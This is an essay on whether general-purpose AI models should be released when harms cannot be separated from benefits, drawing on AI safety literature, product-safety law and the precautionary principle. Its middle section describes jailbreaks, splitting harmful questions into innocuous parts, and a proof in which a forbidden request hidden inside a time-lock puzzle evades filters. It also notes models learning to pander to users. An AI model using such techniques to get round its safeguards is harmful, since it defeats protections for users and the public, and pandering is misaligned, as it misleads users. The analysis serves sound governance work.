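# Deciding whether a general-purpose AI model is fit for public release when its harms cannot be isolated

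## The release decision and the argument for withholding

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program that has learned patterns from a very large amount of text, images or other data and can do many different tasks, from summarising a contract to writing software. Its developer has to decide who may use it and on what terms. Part of that decision depends on harm, and some harms come from the same abilities that make the model useful. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code". The same correct answer to that request can help the code's owner patch it or help someone else who has obtained the code break in.

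The argument for withholding is that the model should not get a general release if nobody can stop the break-ins without also losing the patches. General release means making a model available to anyone who signs up or downloads it, without vetting.

### From internal use to open weights

Developers can choose among several degrees of release. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted the systems developers announced between 2018 and 2022 into six levels, from closed to open. At the first level, only the developer's own staff can use the model. In a staged release, the developer widens access in steps and studies the effects in between. With hosted access, people use a website or an app while the model runs on the developer's machines. With access through a programming interface, other companies' software sends requests to the model. For a downloadable model, the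 developer publishes the weights, which are the numbers set in training that determine the model's behaviour. For a fully open model, the developer also publishes the training data and code. Staged release fits this scale a little awkwardly, because it describes when access widens while the other levels describe how wide it is. At most of these levels the developer can also gate access by choosing who may use the model.

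The step from hosting a model to publishing its weights matters most for safety. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from the system around it, such as ChatGPT, which adds a chat window, web access and content processing. Filters and account checks belong to the system, so someone who downloads the weights can run the model without them. The developer cannot recall the copies.

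Still, the level of release does not determine how many people can use a model. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates that running Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model at home takes at least eight high-end chips, which cost about $200,000 before servers. A simple chat window, by contrast, opens a model to people with no technical skill, including malicious users.

A company may still use a model internally after withholding it from the public. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, note that developers often use their most advanced systems internally first, and that outsiders know little about how they decide to do so.

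### Four ways to isolate a harm

Isolating a harm means preventing it while leaving the model's benefits largely intact. A developer has four broad methods for doing this, and *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) describes versions of most of them.

The developer can remove the ability from the model. OpenAI took violent and sexual images out of the training data for its image generator DALL-E 2 so that the model would be bad at producing them. Unlearning techniques try to remove abilities after training. According to Ziosi and colleagues, emerging evidence suggests that a model can robustly lack knowledge of a complex scientific field, but simpler tendencies such as toxic language are harder to keep out, and determined users can often bring unlearned abilities back. In the software example, even successful removal would have a drawback, because defenders could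 no longer use the model to find flaws either.

A developer can filter requests by training the model to refuse some of them or by adding a safeguard classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Early filters were crude. For example, DALL-E 2 rejected the prompt "Joe Biden announcing his campaign, wearing a funny hat".

A developer can restrict what each user can access. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes giving answers in risky categories only to people who have verified their identity. An identity check costs under $2 a person, and for the riskiest categories the developer could ask for a professional certificate.

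A developer can also restrict the timing and scale of access by capping requests or releasing the model in stages. This works only while the developer keeps control of the weights. In 2022 Stability AI first released its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted version and planned to publish the weights later, but according to Solaiman they leaked after 12 days.

### Why isolation fails

The same output can serve good and bad purposes. In what Wybitul calls the dual-use dilemma, whether an answer does harm depends on who asked and why, and the text of the request does not contain that information. A user can supply a reassuring story, but an attacker can invent one. Refusing to answer fails legitimate users, while answering lets an attacker split a plainly harmful question into innocuous-looking ones and combine the answers. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (2026)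 gives the example of a model that avoids every topic to do with children, which blocks abusers but also blocks the child-safety experts who want to use the model against them. The experts may then turn to open-weight models, which the abusers already know how to customise.

Other harms involve no attacker. A trait that helps one user can hurt another, as when a chatbot's warm agreement encourages a shy person but reinforces a troubled person's delusion. Developers train models partly on human approval, and Ziosi and colleagues describe how this teaches models to pander to users at the expense of truth. The harm may also build up over months of chats that are not alarming individually, but most tests of a model's behaviour cover only short exchanges.

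Filters also make detection errors, blocking some harmless requests (false positives) and letting some harmful ones through (false negatives). People also search for jailbreaks, ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. One public competition produced over 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies. Dutt (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, found that the rate of harmful output falls as a developer uses more computing power on filtering, then levels off above zero.

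*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that no outside filter can be perfect for every model. The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic message that a sender can seal quickly but that takes a fixed amount of computation to open. An attacker seals a forbidden request inside a prompt that looks innocent. The model has enough computing power to open the puzzle and obey the request. The filter has to run much faster than the model (otherwise it could be used as the model), so it cannot open the puzzle in time and detects nothing unusual. The paper acknowledges that the model in the proof is contrived. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee but gives little indication of how many attacks a decent filter stops in practice.

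These failures need different remedies. Better detectors reduce detection errors, but no detector that reads only text can resolve a truly dual-use request. Knowing who the user is might resolve it. For a trait that harms some users, vetting helps only if the developer can tell who is vulnerable, and the users themselves may not know whether they are.

### The premises and the objections

The argument for withholding runs as follows:

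1. The model causes serious harm.
2. No available method isolates that harm.
3. A product with a serious harm that no method can isolate should not go to everyone.
4. So the model should not get general release.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to deny one of them. The critic could argue that the harm can still be isolated by user or by time where changing the model and filtering have failed, that the benefits outweigh the harm, or that people could do the same harm just as well without the model.

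Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, argues that nobody can ensure that a general-purpose device, "like, say, a computer, or a pen", never causes harm. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw the same comparison in a passage that the Berkman Klein Center (2024) quotes. If isolating a harm meant guaranteeing its absence, it would be true that a general-purpose model's harms cannot be isolated, but the argument for withholding would be useless because it would also forbid pens and nearly everything else. Isolation therefore has to be a matter of degree, judged by how much of the harm a method prevents and how much of the benefit it removes.

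Howard would leave models open, regulate risky applications, and hold people liable for what they do. He fears that power would become dangerously concentrated if a few companies kept the full models and offered the public only narrow services. I think any comparison should count that risk as a drawback of withholding. But his remedy suits harms that the law can address afterwards and where one offender can do only limited damage. Anderljung and Hazell agree that acting late, against the misuse itself, is usually more precise. They make an exception where the harm is very large or later defences are weak, and nuclear weapons are their clearest case. Whether a given model falls under that exception is a factual question about that model.

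The premise about who should get the product has a different weakness, because it lets one serious harm rule out release whatever the benefits. Ziosi and colleagues list as unresolved whether a single unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable. Product safety law has its own tests for this. Companies have also written their own rules on it and then changed them. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of developers' safety frameworks, records one developer whose policy for models with a "high" risk of helping to bring about a catastrophe went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The newer rule is closer to the argument above, since it permits release only once safeguards have reduced the risk to a moderate level.

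Isolation by user may cause little inconvenience. Wybitul estimates that even a badly tuned system, one that demanded verification for every question related to pathogens, would affect only 0.85 percent of queries. That supports vetting in a narrow specialist field, but it is less informative about writing and checking software, which makes up a large part of these models' use.

### Marginal risk

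Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with other available tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a six-step procedure for assessing the marginal risk of open-weight models. The analyst names the threat and the people behind it, describes the risk that exists without the model, and describes the existing defences. The analyst then gives evidence for the risk the model adds, assesses how easily defenders could adapt, and states the assumptions behind the analysis. Six of the seven earlier misuse studies checked in the paper were incomplete by this standard.

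They tried the procedure on two cases. They judged the added risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged the added risk from sexual images of real people made without consent to be considerable, because open image models let people with no special skill make pictures of a particular person, and safeguards on such models are easy to get around. The first judgment dates from early 2024 and has aged. By February 2026, OpenAI was describing models that work alone for hours or days on complex tasks, and was offering the riskier cyber abilities through a vetting scheme.

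How much risk a release appears to add depends on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviewed company policies and found developers inconsistent about whether they compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. Comparing with available models lets risk rise gradually. If each release may add 5 percent to the risk left by the last, ten releases can add about 63 percent without any one of them looking reckless. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, warns of this "boiling frog" effect. It also points out that accidents, such as bad health advice, are likely to grow with the number of users. A rival's equally careless chatbot is therefore a poor excuse for releasing a new one, because it does not protect the new chatbot's users.

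### Comparing the options

All of this fits into one comparison. For each release option *r*,

**net value(*r*) = benefit(*r*) − marginal harm(*r*)**

where both terms count only what the option adds to a world in which the developer does not release the model. The harm has to be an absolute amount. As *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) puts it, a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks. The developer should then pick the option with the highest net value.

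Here is a small example for a model that finds flaws in software. **Every number in it is invented**, and the units are arbitrary.

| Option | Benefit | Marginal harm | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 110 | 90 | 20 |
| Hosted for everyone, no filter | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Hosted for everyone, with a filter | 70 | 12 | 58 |
| Vetted users only | 55 | 3 | 52 |
| No release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

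The filter stops 80 percent of the harm and removes 30 percent of the benefit, and general release with the filter is the best option. If attackers find jailbreaks and the filter stops only half the harm, marginal harm rises to 30, net value drops to 40, and vetted access becomes the better choice. General release still does more good than harm in that case, so its defenders have to show that it is better than the best alternative, not only that its benefits exceed its harms. Opponents have then justified vetting users, but not withholding the model from everyone.

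Anderljung and Hazell express the trade-off as a product of two ratios. The first is the harm of the misuses divided by the value of the uses. The second is the share of harm a restriction removes divided by the share of benefit it removes, which measures how well the restriction is targeted. A product above 1 means the restriction removes more harm than benefit. For the working filter, the product is 60/100 × 80/30 = 1.6. For the weakened filter it is 1, so that filter does no better than no filter.

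A low marginal risk favours wider release only if a larger share of the harm than of the benefit would occur anyway through a rival's product. Suppose that, in the example, a rival already sells a similar model, so that three quarters of the harm would happen anyway. Presumably much of the benefit would too. If that share is also three quarters, every figure in the table shrinks to a quarter of its size and the ranking stays the same.

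Real developers have no such table. Rare and very severe harms have little history to estimate from, and one uncertain entry in the harm column can outweigh all the others. The precautionary principle deals with how to act on such a guess. It is a family of rules that allow or require protective action before anyone has proved a serious harm.

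## Vaccines, magnets and restricted drugs in product safety law

Judges and regulators have dealt with inseparable harms for decades, mostly in medicines and household goods. Courts usually decide after an injury whether the seller has to pay, while regulators can decide earlier whether anyone may sell the product, and to whom.

### Comment k and the rabies vaccine

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, academics and practising lawyers, publishes Restatements, which summarise the law that American courts have built up case by case. Section 402A of its Restatement (Second) of Torts makes sellers strictly liable for injuries from defective and unreasonably dangerous products, meaning that they are liable even if they took all possible care. Under the older rule of negligence, the injured person has to show that the maker behaved unreasonably. *Categorical Liability for Manifestly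 Unreasonable Designs* (Toke, 1996) reports that thirty-seven states had adopted the Restatement's version of strict liability by the end of the 1980s.

Comment k is a note to section 402A about products that nobody yet knows how to make safe. Its main example is the rabies vaccine of the time, which fairly often did serious damage (Climate Change and Public Health Law Site, *§ 402A. Special Liability of Seller of Product for Physical Harm*, 2002). The vaccine was still worth selling because rabies led to a dreadful death. Comment k calls such a product "unavoidably unsafe" but not defective, provided that the maker prepares it properly and gives proper directions and warnings, and that the product has a benefit to weigh against its risk. Under those conditions, the maker is not strictly liable.

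Comment k adds that, for this reason, many drugs of this kind can legally reach patients only through a doctor. The comment is therefore less useful to a seller who wants to supply everybody, because in the typical case a trained person stands between the product and the user.

Courts disagree about which products count as unavoidably dangerous. In late 1978 a mother in California took her baby, Elizabeth Kearl, to a county clinic for an oral polio vaccine made from weakened live virus. The clinic's information sheet listed the risk of permanent paralysis as about one in 4 million vaccinations and stated that people in close contact with the vaccinated person were also at risk. It also mentioned an injected vaccine, made from killed virus, with no known risk of paralysis. About four weeks later Elizabeth began to develop paralysis. A jury awarded $800,000 against the manufacturer, but a California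 appeals court reversed the judgment in *Kearl v. Lederle Laboratories* (Sabraw, 1985) because the trial judge should first have decided whether the vaccine was unavoidably dangerous.

Under Sabraw's test, the judge hears evidence without the jury and decides whether to exempt a product from strict liability. The product is exempt only if it was meant to give an exceptionally important benefit, its risk was both substantial and unavoidable, and keeping it available matters more than holding its maker strictly liable. A substantial risk is one of death or lasting disability, rather than of a minor harm such as a rash. A risk is unavoidable only if it was as low as the science of the day allowed and no alternative product could serve the full purpose equally well. The killed vaccine might not count as an alternative, because it protected recipients but did not stop them from carrying the virus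 to others.

Whether a product is fit for sale can also change after its release. Once wild polio had disappeared from the United States, the live vaccine was causing nearly all of the country's few remaining cases, and in 2000 health officials switched entirely to the killed vaccine.

Sabraw wanted courts to decide product by product whether to exempt a drug from strict liability for design defects, and complained that they were granting exemptions in a "routine and mechanical fashion". Three years later, in Brown v. Superior Court, the California Supreme Court rejected that approach and exempted all prescription drugs. It feared that makers who could not predict a judge's decision would hold back useful medicines. Many other states still decide case by case. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third), published in 1998, a prescription drug is defective in design only if reasonable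 doctors who knew its risks and benefits would not prescribe it to any class of patients. A drug that helps one group and badly harms another is not defective under this rule, because doctors are expected to keep it from the second group.

None of this helps someone who is injured anyway. Sabraw conceded that children like Elizabeth might unfairly bear the burden of protecting everyone else, and saw merit in government compensation for them. Congress set up a compensation programme for childhood vaccine injuries the following year.

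### Safer designs and whole categories

For most other products, American courts judge a design by the risk-utility test, which compares the design's risks with its benefits in light of the alternatives. California's version, which the jury in the Kearl case heard, lists the gravity and likelihood of the harm, the feasibility and cost of a safer design, and any drawbacks the safer design would have for the product and its users.

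Many courts go further and require the plaintiff to prove a reasonable alternative design, a practical change that would have made the product much safer without spoiling it or making it too expensive. In a 1981 case that Sabraw discusses, the maker of a contraceptive pill also sold one with half as much oestrogen that worked equally well. The injured woman could point to the weaker pill as the safer design, and she won. Finding such a design is much like isolating a harm in an AI model, and both are difficult when no safer version exists.

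In that situation the plaintiff usually loses. Category liability would instead make the manufacturer pay whenever a type of product does more harm than good, even if nobody could have built a safer one. New Jersey's Supreme Court accepted the idea in 1983 in O'Brien v. Muskin. A man dived into a shallow above-ground swimming pool and hit his head when his hands slid apart on the vinyl bottom. The court held that a jury could find the pool's risks greater than its usefulness without proof of a safer pool. Toke counts only three times that American courts have accepted category liability, and the legislature overrode them each time.

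New Jersey's 1987 statute has a narrow exception that lets a plaintiff win without showing an alternative design if the product is egregiously unsafe, has little or no usefulness, and either hides its risks from ordinary users or threatens serious injury to other people. The Restatement (Third) mentions a similar exception for a "manifestly unreasonable design" and illustrates it with an exploding joke cigar. A general-purpose AI model would hardly fit either exception, because both require the product to be nearly useless.

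Supporters of category liability argue that some buyers cannot judge extreme risks sensibly, that making manufacturers pay for injuries would push the worst products off the market, and that higher prices would spread the cost of the remaining injuries across all buyers. Toke, who wanted the Institute to delete the exception, replied that courts would have to decide whether society is better off with cigarettes, alcohol, handguns or trampolines. A lawsuit is poorly suited to that question because the court hears from one injured person and one company, while the outcome affects millions of users. He also expected every plaintiff without an alternative design to plead the exception, which would leave little of the ordinary rule.

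Much of this objection is about who should decide whether a whole category of product stays on the market. It gives courts a reason to hold back, but it does not show that a legislature or an agency would be wrong to ban the category.

### Magnets sold to adults and swallowed by children

American shops began selling sets of small, powerful magnets around 2009, mainly as desk toys and puzzles. A common set holds 216 balls, each five millimetres across, and costs less than $20. If a child swallows two of the magnets, they can pull together inside the gut and kill the tissue trapped between them. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission's rule *Safety Standard for Magnets* (2022) cites a study of 596 young patients at 25 children's hospitals, about 46 percent of whom needed a procedure such as endoscopy or surgery. The commission knows of seven deaths, two of them outside the United States.

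The strength of the magnets is part of what people pay for, so a maker cannot remove the danger and keep the same product. The early solution was an age label. A federal toy standard already barred small magnets above a certain strength from toys for children under 14, and the desk sets were usually about ten times stronger than that limit. In 2011 the commission's staff began warning companies not to market the sets to children. Some sellers improved their labels and restricted their marketing, but reports of injured children continued.

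The labels affected who bought the sets more than who swallowed the magnets. In CPSC's hospital sample for 2010 to 2021, only 42 of 1,119 relevant cases involved someone aged 14 or over. Children found loose magnets at home or got them from friends, and teenagers used them as imitation tongue and lip piercings. CPSC also found at least 66 reported incidents in which the product carried both an age label and a warning about swallowing magnets, compared with 14 in which the report mentioned that it had neither. These counts show that prominent labels often failed to prevent incidents, but they are weak evidence by themselves because they leave out how many labelled sets were on sale and how many injuries the labels prevented.

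Child-resistant packaging would not have helped much either. The usual test is for children under five, and most of the victims were older. The packaging would also work only if owners took apart each sculpture after use and put hundreds of tiny magnets back in the box.

By July 2012 the commission had persuaded ten of the thirteen leading distributors to stop selling the sets. In 2014 it issued a rule that extended the toy standard's limits to magnet sets for adults. Zen Magnets, by then the only company the rule targeted, challenged it in court, and a federal appeals court struck it down in November 2016.

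Ebel (2016) wrote for the majority in *Zen Magnets, LLC v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* that the commission had not done its calculations properly. It had estimated that its rule on magnet sets would prevent about 900 injuries a year, but only nine of the 86 hospital reports behind the estimate definitely involved magnet sets. It had used figures from before its 2012 crackdown and had not explained why the later fall in injuries would not last. It had also ignored teachers and researchers, who used the magnets to demonstrate, for example, the structure of proteins. Christophi reported for Courthouse News that the dissenting judge, Robert Bacharach, thought the evidence of an unreasonable risk was sufficient.

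The sets returned to the market, and the injuries rose again. These are the commission's estimates of emergency-room cases that involved, or probably involved, the kinds of magnet it wanted to regulate:

| Years | Status of the 2014 rule | Cases a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2013 | Not yet issued | 2,300 |
| 2014–2016 | Issued, then in force | 1,300 |
| 2017–2021 | Struck down | 2,400 |

About 80 percent of these cases involved unidentified magnets, and the 2012 crackdown had already cleared much of the market before the rule existed, so the fall in cases cannot be attributed entirely to the rule. The figures are better evidence of the harm from the magnet sets themselves. Cases fell by nearly half when the sets were scarce and rose again when they came back, which is less likely to be coincidence than a fall alone.

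In 2022 the commission issued a new rule that keeps the strength limit for any loose magnet small enough to swallow and extends it to magnetic jewellery and similar products. The rule exempts magnets sold solely to educators, researchers, professionals and industrial users for their work, which addresses part of the court's complaint about teachers. Hobby groups sued, and the same appeals court upheld the rule in *MagnetSafety.org v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (Moritz, 2025).

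This time the commission had based its main calculation only on injuries it could clearly link to the regulated products. There were more than 700 of these a year, and they cost society $51.8 million. The commission estimated that the rule would cost buyers and sellers between $2 million and $35 million a year. At the top of that range, the rule would have to prevent about two thirds of the counted harm to break even, and less if some of the unidentified magnets were also regulated products. Moritz accepted the imperfect data because the commission had admitted the gaps and had asked the industry for better figures but received none.

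The rule applies only to magnets made after October 21, 2022, so older sets may still be in homes. *More kids are swallowing magnets, despite stricter safety rules* (Pakanati, 2025) reports on a study in which the United States still ranked first among countries where children swallow magnets.

### The power to ban

The commission wrote both magnet rules as safety standards, but it can also ban products. Section 8 of the Consumer Product Safety Act (US Code, *Banned hazardous products*, 2021) allows it to ban a product that presents an unreasonable risk of injury if "no feasible consumer product safety standard" would adequately protect the public. The commission used this power in 1988 to ban lawn darts, heavy pointed darts for a garden game, after warning labels and a rule against selling them as toys had failed to keep them from children.

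Section 8 is the closest legal equivalent of the argument for withholding a model. Under both, a product should stay off the market if it does serious harm that no available method can prevent. But section 8 also requires the commission to find, before it issues a ban, that the ban's benefits bear a reasonable relationship to its costs and that no less burdensome requirement would do. A ban therefore needs more than a harm that cannot be separated from the product. Courts also expect solid evidence of the harm. Ebel cites a 1983 decision in which the court rejected the commission's case on a cancer risk because a prediction of "up to 51 in a million" gave the judges no basis for review.

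Zen Magnets argued that the 2014 rule was really a ban because nobody could sell the company's magnets under it, but the court did not need to decide the question. The answer depends on how the product is described. A desk toy can use weak or large magnets, so a feasible standard exists for desk toys, but for someone who wants tiny, strong magnets, the rule bans the product. Removing a dangerous ability from an AI model creates the same ambiguity, because a regulator may see a safer version of the model while a security researcher sees a different and much less useful tool.

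Section 8 also fits AI less well because CPSC cannot count restricted access as a feasible standard, although restricted access is among the main alternatives to withholding an AI model. When members of the public suggested identity checks or adult signatures for magnet purchases, CPSC replied that the Act lets it set performance requirements and require warnings or instructions, but not restrict sales. It also doubted that checks would help much, since children get the magnets from many places other than shops.

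### Drugs behind a checkpoint

Drug regulators can restrict who gets a product. In the late 1950s doctors in many countries gave pregnant women the sedative thalidomide for morning sickness, and thousands of children were born with severely malformed limbs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved thalidomide in 1998 for a painful complication of leprosy, and later for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The drug treats the cancer and damages embryos by binding to the same protein, so nobody has been able to separate the two effects. Isotretinoin, which clears severe acne, can also cause serious birth defects.

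American pharmacies supply isotretinoin only through the iPLEDGE programme, which began in 2006. Prescribers, pharmacies and patients must all enrol. Originally, a patient who could become pregnant took two pregnancy tests before treatment and another every month, and agreed to use two forms of contraception or abstain from sex. Each month the pharmacy checked with the central system before dispensing at most 30 days' supply. The thalidomide programme is similar, but also requires men to use condoms because the drug passes into semen.

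Very few pregnancies are known to have occurred among American thalidomide patients, partly because the drug is used to treat multiple myeloma, which mostly affects older people. Isotretinoin is a harder test of prescribing restrictions because many of its patients are young women. Its iPLEDGE programme replaced a less strict one that relied on prescription stickers, but some patients have still become pregnant while taking the drug.

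The burden fell on every patient, and anyone who missed the first deadline for collecting the drug could face a 19-day wait before trying again. More than three quarters of an FDA advisory committee voted to abolish that wait, according to AAD, the American dermatologists' association. In February 2026 the agency approved a lighter version of the programme, to take effect 180 days later (FDA, *iPLEDGE Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)*). Under the new version, patients who miss the seven-day collection window can repeat the test at once, and prescribers can let them test at home during and after treatment, according to NCPA's *FDA approves modifications to iPLEDGE REMS for isotretinoin* (2026). Tests before treatment must still take place in a medical setting.

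Home testing makes it easier to falsify results. FDA's *Questions and Answers on the iPLEDGE REMS* tells prescribers to take steps against this and to keep recording every test. The agency has accepted a somewhat weaker check in return for easier access. An AI developer faces the same tradeoff when it decides how strictly to vet users.

### The European definition of a safe product

The European Union's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied to sellers since December 2024, covers consumer products that more specific EU safety laws do not. It allows only safe products on the market, meaning those that, in normal or reasonably foreseeable use, present no risk or "only the minimum risks compatible with the product's use". Any remaining risks must also be acceptable and consistent with a high level of consumer protection. A separate law, the Product Liability Directive, governs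 whether an injured person can claim compensation.

The definition requires a product's risk to be both the lowest compatible with its use and acceptable. A product can meet the first requirement and fail the second, so a seller cannot defend an unacceptable risk by showing that nobody could make the product safer. However, the regulation does not classify a product as dangerous merely because a less risky one exists.

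The assessment must also consider who will use the product, especially the risks to vulnerable consumers such as children, older people and people with disabilities. An "adults only" label is not enough if children will foreseeably obtain the product. If a product learns or changes after sale, the assessment must cover those functions too.

### What a seller would have to do

Suppose a seller has made a product as safe as possible and it still seriously harms some people. In an ordinary design case, the lack of any safer design would usually protect the seller, however many people the product hurt. Under comment k, as Sabraw applied it, the seller could avoid strict liability by proving that the product has an exceptionally important benefit and no equally good alternative, and by warning users plainly. This defense works best when the person at risk reads the warning and gets the benefit.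 It works poorly when the person at risk is a toddler who finds a magnet under the sofa, or when a stranger uses an AI model to attack a company's systems.

The magnet rule would require more of the seller, who would have to count injuries to people who were never supposed to have the product and weaken the public version if labels did not protect them. Professionals could keep the full-strength version. If no weakened version was feasible, section 8 would allow a complete ban, but only after the agency had weighed what users would lose. Under the European definition, the seller would have to begin by considering the vulnerable people likely to use the product, and keep it off the market if the remaining risk to them was unacceptable.

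A scheme like the isotretinoin programme would let the seller keep selling the full-strength product to people who pass a check, and would require a new check before each limited supply. This depends on having a reliable test. A laboratory can test for pregnancy, but no comparable test exists for an intention to break into computers or a susceptibility to delusions.

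## Claude Opus 4 and the precautionary principle

The American magnet rules rested on thousands of injuries that hospitals had already treated, but a developer who fears a biological attack has no such count. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it suspected that the model might help people with little training make a biological weapon, and its tests could neither confirm this nor rule it out. The precautionary principle is a guide to acting under that kind of doubt, but it has several versions, which do not all lead to the same release decision.

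### Three versions of the principle

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under Principle 15, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage. Somebody still has to work out what each possible measure costs and achieves, and choose among them.

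The *Wingspread Statement*, written in 1998 by a group of scientists, lawyers and environmental campaigners, is a more demanding version of the precautionary principle. It places the burden of proof on the people who propose an activity rather than on the public. They must also involve those whom the activity may affect and examine every alternative, including no action. For a new AI model, the burden would fall on the developer. The statement does not specify how much proof is enough, which is a problem because no developer can prove that a general-purpose model is harmless.

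The European Commission wrote its *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) to give officials guidance they could apply. According to the EU's own summary, EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, a precautionary measure must be proportionate to the chosen level of protection and consistent with measures in similar cases. Officials must examine the benefits and drawbacks of both action and inaction, and review the measure as the science develops. A Commission press release adds that a measure should last as long as the data remain incomplete and the risk remains too high to impose on society. The measure may shift the burden of proof by making someone responsible for producing the missing evidence, but it doesn't have to.

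### The paralysis objection and three replies

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that the strong version of the principle "leads in no direction at all". That version, as he explains in the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, reverses the burden of proof and applies even to threats that are neither serious nor irreversible. He objects that every option carries some risk. A regulator who keeps a new drug off the market until someone proves it safe protects patients from side effects, but other patients may die of the disease in the meantime. The strong version would therefore forbid both selling the drug and delaying it, because either might cause harm.

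The same problem arises with a model that is good at biology, because releasing it may help an attacker and withholding it may slow work on a vaccine. The objection is weak against the Rio version, which forbids nothing. It is stronger against the Wingspread version, which requires people to examine the alternatives but gives no rule for choosing among them when all of them are risky.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner replied in 2006 by limiting when the principle applies. In his version, people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule known as maximin. He borrowed three conditions for using it from John Rawls. People must lack reliable probabilities, they must care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and the other options must have outcomes they cannot accept. Gardiner added that the outcomes must be realistic, so that the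 rule does not apply to every imaginable disaster.

Sunstein proposed a replacement, the Anti-Catastrophe Principle, in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*. It applies only when the worst case is catastrophic and nobody can assign it a probability. It supports special measures against that worst case, but takes account of what they cost and whether they create serious dangers themselves.

Daniel Steel, another philosopher, kept the principle general and demanded proportionality, which for him means consistency and efficiency. Consistency requires that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution not also forbid it. Efficiency favours the less costly of the precautions that pass this test. To apply the consistency test, people have to say in advance how bad a harm must be, and how good the evidence for it, before the principle applies. They then have to hold the precaution to the same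 thresholds as the activity.

### One release decision under each version

Suppose a model speeds up medical research but might help someone carry out an attack that kills a million people. Nobody can estimate how likely the attack is, and no rival offers a comparable model. **The figures are invented.**

| Option | Deaths a year from lost benefits | Could the model still help with an attack? |
|---|---|---|
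| General release, no filter | 0 | Yes, easily |
| General release with a filter | 10 | Yes, with a jailbreak |
| Vetted users only | 120 | Yes, through a dishonest user or a stolen account |
| No release | 200 | No |

The Rio version of the precautionary principle supports the filter, which is cost-effective. It would support withholding the model only if somebody could show that this was cost-effective too. Under a strict reading of Wingspread, the developer has to delay release because it cannot prove that the filter will work. The Commission's version allows either the filter or a temporary delay, provided that officials compare the costs and set a date for review.

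Maximin ignores how likely an outcome is. A filter that makes the attack much harder still leaves a worst case of a million deaths, so only withholding avoids it. But Gardiner's second condition requires that people care little about the gain they would give up, and it fails here because that gain is 200 lives a year. If the model mainly helped people write emails faster, the condition would hold and the rule would recommend withholding. The realism condition can also change the answer. If nobody could realistically get past the vetting, the worst case for vetted access would be 120 deaths, fewer than the 200 from withholding.

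Sunstein's catastrophe rule clearly supports the filter and leaves anything stricter to judgement. Withholding the model instead of releasing it with the filter would lead to another 190 deaths a year, so it saves lives on average only if the filtered model adds more than a 190-in-a-million chance of an attack each year, or about 1 in 5,300. Nobody in the example knows whether the added risk is that high.

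For Steel, the answer depends on the harm threshold. If a few hundred deaths are enough to trigger the principle, withholding the model triggers it too and fails the consistency test. If only a mass-casualty event counts, withholding passes, and efficiency then favours the filter as long as it gives adequate protection. Steel and Sunstein can therefore accept a filter that a literal use of maximin would reject.

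### Testing Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy ties a model's protections to its abilities. One threshold is the ability to give significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to people who have only a basic scientific or technical background. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that a model needs stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3, if it has reached the threshold or if the company has not yet established that the model is far enough below it. The developer therefore bears the burden of proof, much as under Wingspread, but failing to meet it has milder consequences, because the developer can still sell the model once the protections are in place.

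The most direct test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) was a planning trial. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while others could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. People without a model scored 25 percent on average, those with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42 percent, and those with Opus 4 scored 63 percent, which was 2.53 times the average without a model.

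Anthropic had decided beforehand that a factor of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a factor of 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4 was just within the acceptable range, but the groups were small. The averages with and without Opus 4 each had a margin of 13 percentage points. At the extremes of those margins, the factor could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3, although both averages are unlikely to be that far off at once. All the participants also made critical errors, so a higher score did not mean a workable weapon.

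The other results were mixed. In two long virology tasks, a score below 50 percent would have ruled out the dangerous ability and a score above 80 percent would have indicated it. Opus 4 scored 83 percent on one and 72 percent on the other. Biosecurity specialists who spent three days questioning the models found that Opus 4 posed substantially more risk in some steps towards a weapon and also made mistakes that would have stopped many attackers. But Opus 4 beat the experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 and far short of Anthropic's threshold of 27. A test that combined virology questions with images was no longer informative, because even Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the human average.

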